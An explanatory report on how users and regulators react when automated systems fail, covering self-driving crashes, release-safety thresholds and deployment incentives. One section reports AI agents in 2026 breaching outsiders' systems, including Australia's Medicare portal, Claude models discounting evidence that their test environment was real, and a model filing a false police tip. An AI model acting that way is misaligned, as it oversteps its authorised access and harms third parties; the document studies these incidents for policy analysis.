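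Self-driving cars create a different conflict between what people want for themselves and for others. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans about cars that must kill either a passenger or pedestrians. In one study, 76% said it would be more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill 10 pedestrians. In another, people imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they were to buy a car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them to save more lives and 50 for one that would protect them.

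These participants didn't want the government to impose the outcome they considered more moral, unlike the students, who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok. Average support for legally requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers was below the midpoint of the scale. The median likelihood of buying a car was 21 if the government regulated its choices this way and 59 if it didn't. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a rule could cost lives overall by delaying cars that are safer in other ways.

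All of these answers were hypothetical, including those about buying, so they show a conflict between two stated preferences. They still make it harder to infer public approval from sales, because a car that puts its passengers' safety above everyone else's might sell better than the car its buyers think other people should have.

Social pressure probably explains little of the use of driverless taxis or health chatbots. Someone who takes an ordinary taxi, for example, doesn't fall behind her friends. The pressure is likely to be stronger at school and at work, where someone who avoids AI may have to compete with people who use it.

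### Is this the same as the privacy paradox?

Researchers have argued for years about the "privacy paradox", in which people say they value their privacy but give away personal data for small benefits. More recently, many users of health chatbots have uploaded medical information despite worrying about who will see it. Some researchers conclude that people don't really care about privacy, while others blame confusing settings and a lack of real choice.

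The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that people who say they value privacy but share their data are not necessarily being inconsistent. Sharing data with one company for one purpose reveals a judgment about that risk, whereas a survey answer can describe how much someone values privacy in general. Similarly, a patient may show a chatbot her blood test and still want strict laws on medical data. This argument is weaker when the survey question is as specific as the choice. If the patient said she would never upload a blood test and then did, either her answer was wrong or she changed her mind.

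Sometimes a known risk has little effect on behavior. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment in which 610 people could use AI personalization on a simulated shopping site. About half of those who knew the probability of a data leak still adopted the AI, much the same share as in the other conditions. The researchers found no measurable sign that the threat of a leak bothered people beyond the money they might lose. However, a leak from a simulated shop is much less frightening than a leak of real medical records.

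People's choices can also depend on which option they start with. In a field experiment published in 2013, Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, and let them swap. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about a tenth of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. If an AI company turns on a risky feature by default, far more people may therefore use it than would have turned it on themselves.

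## What changes after an automated system visibly fails?

After an automated system visibly fails, public fear can rise, and officials have sometimes revoked a company's permission to operate, but there is little sign that users leave. In the road cases, the people hurt were bystanders rather than customers, so continued use is weak evidence that the public accepts the harm. Companies seem to face worse consequences when they conceal a failure, although AI companies that disclosed theirs are also under investigation.

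### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had deactivated the car's factory-installed emergency braking and relied on the operator, who was looking at her phone. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

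Arizona had been very permissive until the crash. Governor Doug Ducey had authorized tests with no safety operator in the car earlier that month, according to AZPM, a public broadcaster in the state. Eight days after the crash, he suspended Uber's tests (Korosec, 2018, *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*). Fortune (2018) quotes him calling the crash "an unquestionable failure". In May, Uber said it would not return to Arizona whatever the federal inquiry found. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December, with Pennsylvania's permission, after a nine-month break.

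The ban applied only to Uber. In the same month that Uber returned to the road, Waymo started a paid taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs, at first with safety drivers on board. A grand jury later charged the operator of the Uber car with negligent homicide, Smart Cities Dive reports, but prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020.

### Did the death make drivers more afraid?

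The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the share who said yes rose from 63% in December 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after Herzberg's death. Among millennials it rose from 49% to 64%. In the April survey, 63% of adults said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving car.

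A 10-point rise is too large to be chance in surveys of about 1,000 people. But 78% of drivers had been afraid in early 2017, so fewer were afraid after Herzberg's death than a year before it. A Tesla driver using Autopilot also died in California five days after Herzberg, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to the Uber crash.

The increase in fear lasted at least until January 2019, when 71% were afraid. Even so, Insurance Journal (2019) reports that 55% of people in that year's survey expected most cars to be able to drive themselves by 2029.

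Later figures need more care, because AAA changed its method. It interviewed people by telephone in 2019, but by 2021 it was using a panel whose members mostly answered online. The share who said they were unsure was 7% in April 2018 and 32% in 2021, probably because an online form displays "unsure" as an option, while a telephone interviewer may record it only if someone volunteers it. The last column of the table leaves these people out:

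| AAA survey | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust the car | Afraid, as a share of those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | — | — | — |
| December 2017 | 63% | — | — | — |
| April 2018 | 73% | 7% | 20% | 78% |
| January 2019 | 71% | — | — | — |
| January 2020 | about 60% | 28% | 12% | 83% |
| January 2021 | 54% | 32% | 14% | 79% |
| 2022 | 55% | 30% | 15% | 79% |
| 2023 | 68% | 23% | 9% | 88% |
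| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% | 88% |
| January 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% | 82% |

The 2020 figure for fear is 100% minus the shares for the other two answers, which AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports. Digital Trends gives 73% instead of 63% for December 2017, but it appears to have confused that result with the one from April 2018.

The apparent drop in fear after the Tempe crash, from 73% in 2018 to 54% in 2021, may mostly reflect a change in how AAA recorded uncertainty. Among people with a definite view, 78% were afraid in 2018 and 79% in 2021. This calculation assumes that unsure people would otherwise have split like everyone else, which may be wrong.

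Fear of self-driving vehicles rose most between 2022 and 2023, when the share of respondents who were afraid grew by 13 points and, as The Autopian notes, the share who trusted the vehicles fell from 15% to 9%. No single accident comparable to the one in Tempe explains the change. The later drop in fear from 66% to 61% could be chance. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* gives a margin of error of 4.4 points for the 2025 survey, and two surveys with that margin can easily differ by five points even when opinion hasn't changed.

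Bishop reports that 71% of American adults surveyed by Pew in February 2026 were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car. This result doesn't extend AAA's series, because Pew asked all adults about comfort, while AAA asks drivers about fear.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has also surveyed drivers using the same definitions since 2019. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that trust in driver assistance rose over those years, while comfort with fully self-driving taxis and private cars fell. In 2025, 81% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions in a car that drives itself everywhere, compared with 47% for driver assistance. The foundation suspects that news coverage of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes contributed to the public's doubts.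 But driver assistance was also involved in well-publicized deaths in those years, and the evidence for its safety is much weaker than the evidence for Waymo's. Trust seems to have been more closely related to whether a human remains in charge than to the safety record.

### How Cruise lost its permits and then its business

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

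California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had shown it video of the first impact but not of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play the full video to officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging. The company's first reports to federal regulators also omitted the dragging.

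The suspension did Cruise far more damage than the fines. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, and its chief executive resigned in November. The company later paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, and $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. These penalties total about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the business.

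General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi project in December 2024, 14 months after the crash. It blamed the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. Cruise had by then resumed supervised driving in a few cities, so the crash alone didn't close the company. But Cruise lost more than a year of growth, while Waymo kept its permits and gained customers in San Francisco.

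Public opinion barely changed after Cruise's suspension. IoT World Today's *AAA Survey Finds Drivers Don't Trust Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024) reports that 66% of respondents were afraid in AAA's first survey after the suspension, compared with 68% before. Fear was already high, which may have left few people for the news to frighten. We don't know whether riders would have left Cruise, because the service stopped before they had the choice.

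### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. Federal regulators opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus. By early December, Austin's school district had counted at least 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo declined.

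Waymo said nobody had been injured. In December it issued a recall, in the form of a software update for about 3,000 cars, but the district recorded further violations afterward. A second federal agency, which had investigated the death in Tempe, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

Waymo kept operating through all of this, and its ridership kept growing. Passengers have little personal reason to quit over this fault, since it endangers children outside the car, whose parents can't protect them by refusing to ride.

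Texans appear to want something between a ban and the existing rules. In a survey reported by Ardary (2026) in *Poll*, they supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. This reaction differs from leaving a service and doesn't show up in ridership figures.

### The Miami verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, a Tesla driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

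On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The victims' lawyers had accused Tesla of withholding the car's data, which an expert later recovered. Tesla denied deliberately hiding anything. The jury had to decide whether the product was defective and whether its warnings were inadequate, so the size of the award can't be treated as a penalty for concealment.

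Tesla settled at least two other Autopilot lawsuits in the weeks after the verdict. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the award or order a new trial.

Subscriptions to Tesla's Full Self-Driving kept growing, but partly because the company dropped Autopilot, so the growth doesn't show that buyers ignored the verdict. Record car sales don't show it either. Tesla delivered more cars in the quarter of the verdict than in any earlier quarter, but American buyers were rushing to claim a tax credit that expired at the end of September.

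Figures on cancellations before and after August 1 would be more informative, especially if they separated people who had heard of the verdict from those who hadn't. Even then, many subscribers might blame the driver, as the jury mostly did, and see no reason to apply the case to themselves if they are sure they would never reach for a dropped phone.

The $243 million award is also small per customer, at about $140 for each of the 1.74 million subscriptions. If verdicts like this one were rare, Tesla could pass on the whole cost without most buyers noticing.

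### When AI agents broke into other people's systems

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had entered or interfered with outsiders' systems. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counts 19 cases that OpenAI had published by October 16, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the breach happened in June but the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

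Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam but still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

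Officials responded within months. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies in an inquiry, begun in the summer, into possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The European Commission also asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but some lawyers argue that the law exempts testing for research.

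In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Their suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' own warnings about the technology. The suit covers more than the incidents, and the nonprofits might well have brought it without them.

The effect on public opinion is still unclear. Pew and Quinnipiac ran their large American surveys in February and March 2026, before the Medicare breach, so those results are only a baseline. Gallup recorded a rise in the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good, but worry about jobs could explain the rise just as well as the incidents could. To isolate the effect of the incidents, pollsters would have to repeat the earlier questions and ask respondents whether they had heard of the incidents.

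Evidence on use is only slightly better. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI and that use at work is still rising gradually. The figures show no sign of a general retreat, but they would still count a business as a user if it had replaced one company's agent with a rival's.

Revenue is a poor measure of users' reaction. OpenAI's annualized revenue was reportedly about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, at $50 billion, but that doesn't show that users stayed. Most people who use chatbots pay nothing, so revenue would hardly change if they left. Companies often sign year-long contracts, and a price cut can lower revenue while the number of users grows. Higher spending by large customers can also hide cancellations by small ones. If 1,000 people cancel $20 monthly subscriptions and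 one company spends $20,000 more a month on agents, revenue stays the same.

Most of Anthropic's reported incidents also took place in tests or inside the company, not during customer use. An office worker who keeps using Claude to edit reports hasn't shown that she would accept an agent breaking into a hospital's computers, because she may reasonably think the two are unrelated.

### Do users stay while officials act?

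The evidence on how users respond to a failure comes mainly from Waymo and Tesla, because Uber's test program had few passengers who could leave and Cruise's riders lost the service. Waymo and Tesla both grew after bad news, but each was also expanding or changing what it sold, and either could have grown faster without the failure.

Their customers had also mostly read about the failures, whereas the people in Dietvorst's experiments who lost confidence in the model had watched it make mistakes. A Waymo passenger who has had 50 smooth rides may give those rides more weight than a news report from another city. Passengers who were inside a taxi when it drove past a school bus would provide a better test of the proposition.

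Every road case involved danger to someone outside the vehicle, and the Medicare breach affected an institution that had not chosen to use the agent. Bystanders have no subscription to cancel, so they can object mainly through regulators and courts. One would therefore expect users to stay while officials step in, even if the public as a whole found the risk unacceptable.

Official action has been much less consistent than the proposition implies. Arizona took eight days to suspend Uber and California took 22 to suspend Cruise, whereas the Tesla verdict came more than six years after the crash. Regulators investigated Waymo over the school buses without stopping its service. It probably helped that Waymo had a good injury record and that no child had been hurt. Arizona and California each suspended a single company and let its competitors continue.

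The claim is weakest for insurers, because no insurer's withdrawal of cover decided the outcome of any of these cases. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, but they did so before the agent incidents.

Comparing Uber and Cruise gives some support to the idea that companies are punished more for concealment than for harm. Uber's car killed someone and was partly to blame, yet the company was testing again within nine months. A human driver started the Cruise accident and the victim lived, but Cruise never again carried passengers without a driver. However, the two cases can't settle whether concealment or harm mattered more, because Uber was running a small test program and Cruise a commercial service, and because California's regulator objected to the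 danger as well as the missing information.

Anthropic doesn't fit the pattern. It disclosed its own incidents and found no attempt by the models to conceal the four break-ins, yet it received subpoenas, as OpenAI did. Disclosure may eventually earn a company milder treatment, but at first it gives investigators incidents to look into.

Any list of known failures is also biased, because it omits those that were successfully concealed. If disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million and being caught hiding it costs $50 million, hiding it is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is below 20%. A serious road accident usually leaves a victim, witnesses and a police report. An agent's intrusion may leave only a few lines in a log that nobody outside the company reads, so the penalty for hiding it would have to be larger to make disclosure worthwhile.

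## How safe should a system be before it is released?

In 2017 two RAND researchers estimated that the United States could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years by allowing self-driving cars once they were slightly safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect. Waiting can still save more lives if early crashes turn the public against the cars. German, British and EU standards compare the cars with human drivers, and none requires the four- or fivefold improvement that people ask for in surveys.

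### What did RAND compare?

RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares three policies, which let companies sell self-driving cars once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. A car that is 75% safer is four times as safe as the average driver, so the 75% policy is closest to what people in China and South Korea wanted.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates yearly road deaths in a future with self-driving cars and in one without. The model's inputs include how quickly people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first and later, whether owners can upgrade old ones, and whether the cars lead people to travel more. The model doesn't predict any of these. The researchers tried 500 scenarios to see whether any favored waiting.

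RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves assume that the software improves largely through experience on the road. In the early-release scenario, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before cars go on sale in the late-release scenario. Buyers adopt the later cars faster, but not fast enough to make up for the 20-year delay.

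Over 30 years, waiting never saved more lives in any of the conditions RAND explored. The results ranged from little difference between the two approaches to more than half a million additional deaths from waiting. Over 15 years, the 10% policy also did better in nearly all conditions, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up working on autonomous vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the study.

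### Where do the extra lives come from?

A much smaller model shows how early release gets ahead. Suppose 400,000 people would die on a country's roads each decade if humans did all the driving. The number of lives that self-driving cars save in a decade is

400,000 × share of miles they drive × reduction in deaths per mile.

Under early release, the cars are only 10% safer in the first decade but improve with use. Under the other policy, they take 20 years to become 90% safer, and people then adopt them more quickly because they are so safe.

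| | First decade | Second decade | Third decade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early release: share of miles | 10% | 40% | 70% | |
| Early release: reduction in deaths per mile | 10% | 75% | 90% | |
| **Early release: lives saved** | 4,000 | 120,000 | 252,000 | 376,000 |
| Waiting: share of miles | 0% | 0% | 20% | |
| Waiting: reduction in deaths per mile | — | — | 90% | |
| **Waiting: lives saved** | 0 | 0 | 72,000 | 72,000 |

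Early release saves 304,000 more lives, but only 4,000 of them in the decade when the cars are barely safer than human drivers. It saves most of them in the third decade, when the cars are equally safe under both policies but far more people use them under early release.

The same arithmetic would support releasing cars that are *more* dangerous than human drivers. If the cars were 10% worse in the first decade, they would cause 4,000 extra deaths, but early release would still save a net 296,000 lives. Kalra and Groves didn't propose this, though Kalra asks whether to allow the cars on the road when they are "like teenage drivers". Someone who objects to such a policy needs a reason other than the total number of deaths, such as that the people who die in the first decade are not the ones who benefit in the third.

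### When does waiting save more lives?

Liu and colleagues argue that the 10% policy could backfire. Cars only slightly safer than human drivers would still have many crashes, and people judge a crash more harshly when a self-driving car is involved, so the crashes might deter people from using the cars for years. Kalra also worries that a backlash could halt the industry, and thinks the right threshold is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

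The first variation below adds a backlash that holds the early cars to 5% of miles after the first decade. In the other two, developers can make the cars 90% safer within 10 years without public use, so the waiting policy delays the cars by only one decade.

| Assumption | Lives saved by early release | Lives saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 376,000 | 72,000 |
| Backlash against the early cars | 37,000 | 72,000 |
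| Fast improvement without public use, with adoption starting from zero | 400,000 | 180,000 |
| Fast improvement without public use, with adoption catching up at once | 400,000 | 396,000 |

If the early cars cause a backlash, waiting saves almost twice as many lives as releasing them early. Waiting saves more lives as long as the early cars stay below about 10% of miles driven in the second and third decades. The calculation may overstate the benefit of early release, because cars that few people use would probably improve more slowly. It may also overstate the benefit of waiting, because a bad crash could cause a backlash against the later cars too.

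So far, backlashes have mostly hurt individual companies. California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but Waymo kept its permits and gained customers. A fault that killed many people in one day might lead to a much broader ban.

Early release can work even if most people are unwilling to ride at first. Only 11% of the Americans surveyed by Shariff and colleagues would ride in a car that was 10% safer than average, but the worked example requires the cars to drive only 10% of miles in the first decade. RAND's scenario also includes a small group of eager early buyers and a skeptical majority. Early release fails only if the majority are still unwilling once the cars are much safer.

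Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that self-driving cars could improve quickly without widespread use. Waymo's record gives some reason to doubt this. According to IIHS, Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, still a tiny amount of driving for a large American city. Research by Waymo found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over their first 56.7 million driverless miles. A company can apparently achieve a large improvement with a small fleet, at least in places it has mapped. However, those miles were public use, so they don't show that private testing would have been enough.

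Faster improvement strengthens the case for waiting only if adoption also catches up. In the last two rows of the table, the cars are equally safe, but slow adoption causes 216,000 more deaths under the waiting policy.

### Could a regulator tell when a car is 10% safer?

Both policies require someone to measure how safe the cars are, and a small improvement is much harder to detect than a large one. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Over 800 million miles they would have about eight, and cars that were 75% safer would have about two. That difference is enough to rule out equal safety by the usual statistical standard.

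For a car only 10% safer than human drivers, the test would take about 38 billion miles. Over that distance, they would have about 384 fatal crashes, and chance alone could easily change that number by 38, the entire expected improvement. Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reports an earlier RAND estimate that demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of miles, or in some cases hundreds of billions.

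The more permissive policy therefore requires nearly 50 times as much evidence, which test fleets could not supply before release. Injury crashes are more common than fatal ones, so testers could detect a reduction in them sooner. At the injury crash rate Waymo uses for human drivers, about 100 million miles would be enough to detect a 10% reduction. But a car that causes fewer injuries doesn't necessarily cause fewer deaths.

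Companies also keep changing the software. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that an update could introduce a major safety problem after the cars have built up a good record. A regulator who approved the cars based on miles driven on the old software would not know whether the new version was still safer than a human driver.

### Who could be worse off?

A system can lower the average accident rate while raising the risk for many people. In the earlier example of country A, 75 of the 100 drivers have no more than 0.6 accidents each per decade, but the other 25 are dangerous enough to raise the average to 1.0. If all 100 switch to a car that has 0.9 accidents per decade, the total falls from 100 to 90, but the 75 safer drivers have more accidents than before. Only the 25 riskiest drivers and the people they would have hit benefit.

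Automated driving can also shift harm from people in cars to people outside them. Koopman and Widen argue that a net reduction in harm is necessary but not sufficient. They say a company must also avoid transferring risk to vulnerable groups, prevent driving that would count as negligent in a human, and follow industry safety standards. A car that drives past stopped school buses could fail these tests even if it made the roads safer overall.

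RAND's model adds up deaths without regard to who dies. A regulator who cares about how deaths are distributed can still release self-driving cars early, but has to monitor crashes by type of victim and be ready to restrict the cars where one group is doing worse.

### What standards have authorities chosen?

Germany chose a standard close to RAND's permissive policy. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed, said that the state should license automated cars only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers. It called this "a positive balance of risks" but did not specify what percentage less harm it required. If the cars meet this standard, the commission said, some unavoidable risk is no reason to keep them off the road, and introducing them may even be a moral duty.

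Germany's ethics commission on automated driving used human driving as its benchmark, rather than the public's stated tolerance for risk. It put the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations and said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. That rule is about how a car should behave in an unavoidable accident, so it doesn't settle whether a safer fleet may put cyclists in slightly more danger. The commission's 14 members, who included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, worked through meetings, expert hearings and test drives.

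Britain set a higher standard in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires careful and competent driving. The government must turn that standard into safety principles, which must also aim for safer roads overall. It published a draft in June in *Automated vehicles* (2026). It decided against requiring more than careful and competent driving because it thought that nobody had defined such a standard and that it could delay the benefits. It also wanted to match a draft United Nations regulation that uses nearly the same words.

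The draft has no numerical target. The government expects that self-driving cars will not drive enough miles in Britain in the near future for a statistically meaningful test, and crash statistics become available only after it has authorized a car. The principles instead describe behavior that examiners can test, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Under the principles, the cars should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, which partly addresses Koopman and Widen's concern.

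This standard is hard to place on RAND's scale because the draft doesn't state how many fewer accidents a careful and competent driver has than an average one. It does specify that any human data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

Surveys had some influence in Britain. The government held workshops and cites DG Cities' finding that a higher standard could significantly increase public support, but it kept the lower "careful and competent" standard. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents had favored that standard and 39% had opposed it. The cars' performance in use will matter more after release, because ministers must report on it every year. The later consultation ran until September 9, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

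The EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles require the absence of unreasonable risk, with human driving as the baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that the rules tie this baseline to the conditions in which a system is designed to operate. It is less clear how developers should deal with concerns that don't show up in net accident statistics. Individual countries still have to interpret the baseline. For one type of lane-keeping system, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a comparison with drivers good enough to enter training as driving examiners.

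American practice depends more on permission for particular places. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approves the areas and conditions in which a company may run driverless cars, and a Waymo filing records one such approval in November 2025. Nationally, operators don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, so federal regulators can count a company's crashes but can't calculate its crash rate. A 2017 House proposal would have exempted some vehicles from existing standards if they were at least as safe overall as other vehicles, but RAND questioned whether the usual tests of equivalent safety made sense for automated cars.

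### How do companies and experts judge "safe enough"?

Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND to study how safe a self-driving car should be before release in 2019, the year after its test car killed Elaine Herzberg. RAND's *Safe Enough* drew on a public survey and interviews with people in industry, government and safety organizations. In *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety*, Blumenthal sorts evidence of safety into measurements such as crash rates, processes such as following technical standards, and thresholds that a car must reach. Comparison with human drivers is strong as a concept but weak in practice, because data on humans driving in the same conditions are scarce. An absolute goal such as zero deaths is easier to apply but weaker as a concept.

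The survey asked people to judge the safety of automated vehicles from different combinations of evidence, and to rank the types of evidence by importance. Crash rates came first by both measures, and the company's own position came last. But people ranked safety advocacy groups second and state or local government sixth, while these positions were reversed in their judgments. People may therefore be wrong about what would persuade them.

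Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a company decides whether to release a system. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out 12 criteria for approving a new version of Waymo's software or its expansion into a new area. One compares the predicted rate of collisions, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark. Another tests how well the car avoids crashes that other road users start, for example by comparing it with a model of an unimpaired driver who never looks away from the danger. Others cover traffic laws, cybersecurity, pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop where they block traffic.

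The people responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. No single criterion decides the outcome. The board also sets the maximum mileage, divides it among cities and approves a gradual rollout, so it can release a system early while limiting the harm an unexpected fault could do. This approach is a compromise between the policies that RAND compared.

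The criteria rely on human performance, simulation and road data from earlier versions, and none depends on what the public says it would accept. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready. As a result, outsiders can't see how much risk Waymo was prepared to accept before release, although they can check its crash record afterwards.

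### Would the same approach work for advanced AI?

Regulators can compare self-driving cars with humans because human crash rates are roughly known, and most accidents are small and happen often enough to count. Some other uses of AI are similar. A hospital can compare an AI triage system with its nurses, try it on a few patients first, and stop using it if it misses too many emergencies.

For a rare catastrophe, such as an AI agent causing a nationwide infrastructure failure, there may be no human error rate to compare with. A clean record would also be very weak evidence of safety. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. It would kill 1,000 people a year on average, far fewer than the 40,000 who die on the roads in the worked example. But it would have a 99% chance of causing no disaster in its first 10 years, and its record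 would then be identical to a perfectly safe system's.

The main advantage of early release is that developers can learn from failures. For example, a car company can fix its software after a crash that kills one person. Early release would lose this advantage if a system's first failure were a catastrophe, because developers would have no earlier failure to learn from and might not get another chance to correct the system.

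AI companies have their own safety frameworks, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for criteria for acceptable risk that include a safety margin. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that methods for judging whether the most advanced models' overall risk is acceptable are still underdeveloped.

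## How does what users tolerate affect the pressure to release AI systems early?

A developer has less reason to delay an AI system if its users will stay after a failure, because losing customers is one of the main ways a failure hurts the developer. Users can punish only the faults they notice. Developers don't always move as fast as they can. Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, though forecasters expect the delay to have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Catastrophic risks fall on people whether or not they use AI, so the number of users is almost no evidence of whether the public accepts those risks, and most Americans say AI is developing too fast.

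### When would a developer release?

Deployment pressure means the commercial, competitive and political incentives to release a system sooner than developers would based on safety work alone. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Each month of waiting costs a developer *R* in lost profit. The chance that the system causes a serious failure starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *k* as safety work continues, so after *t* months it is *p*₀ × e^(−*kt*). A failure costs society *L*, and the developer bears a share *s* of that loss through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. The developer's expected cost is

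*R* × *t* + *s* × *L* × *p*₀ × e^(−*kt*)

The first part grows by *R* each month, while the second shrinks by about *k* times its current size. The developer does best to wait until the two changes are equal, which happens when the chance of failure has fallen to

*R* ÷ (*s* × *L* × *k*)

The starting risk *p*₀ doesn't appear in this result, so the developer delays a more dangerous system for longer but releases it at the same chance of failure.

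Suppose waiting costs $100 million a month, a failure costs society $50 billion, the chance of failure starts at 50%, and *k* is 0.1, so safety work removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each month:

| Share of the loss that the developer bears | Months of waiting | Chance of failure at release | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 2% | $1 billion |
| 10% | 9 | 20% | $10 billion |
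| 4% or less | 0 | 50% | $25 billion |

Releasing 23 months sooner saves the developer in the second row $2.3 billion in waiting costs and adds $9 billion to society's expected loss.

Users affect this decision through the share *s*. In the second row, the developer might expect a failure to cost it $2 billion in damages and fines and $3 billion in lost business, a total of 10% of $50 billion. If its customers would stay after a failure, it would lose only the $2 billion, so the share would drop to 4% and the developer would do best to release immediately. Stricter liability or regulation would raise the share again.

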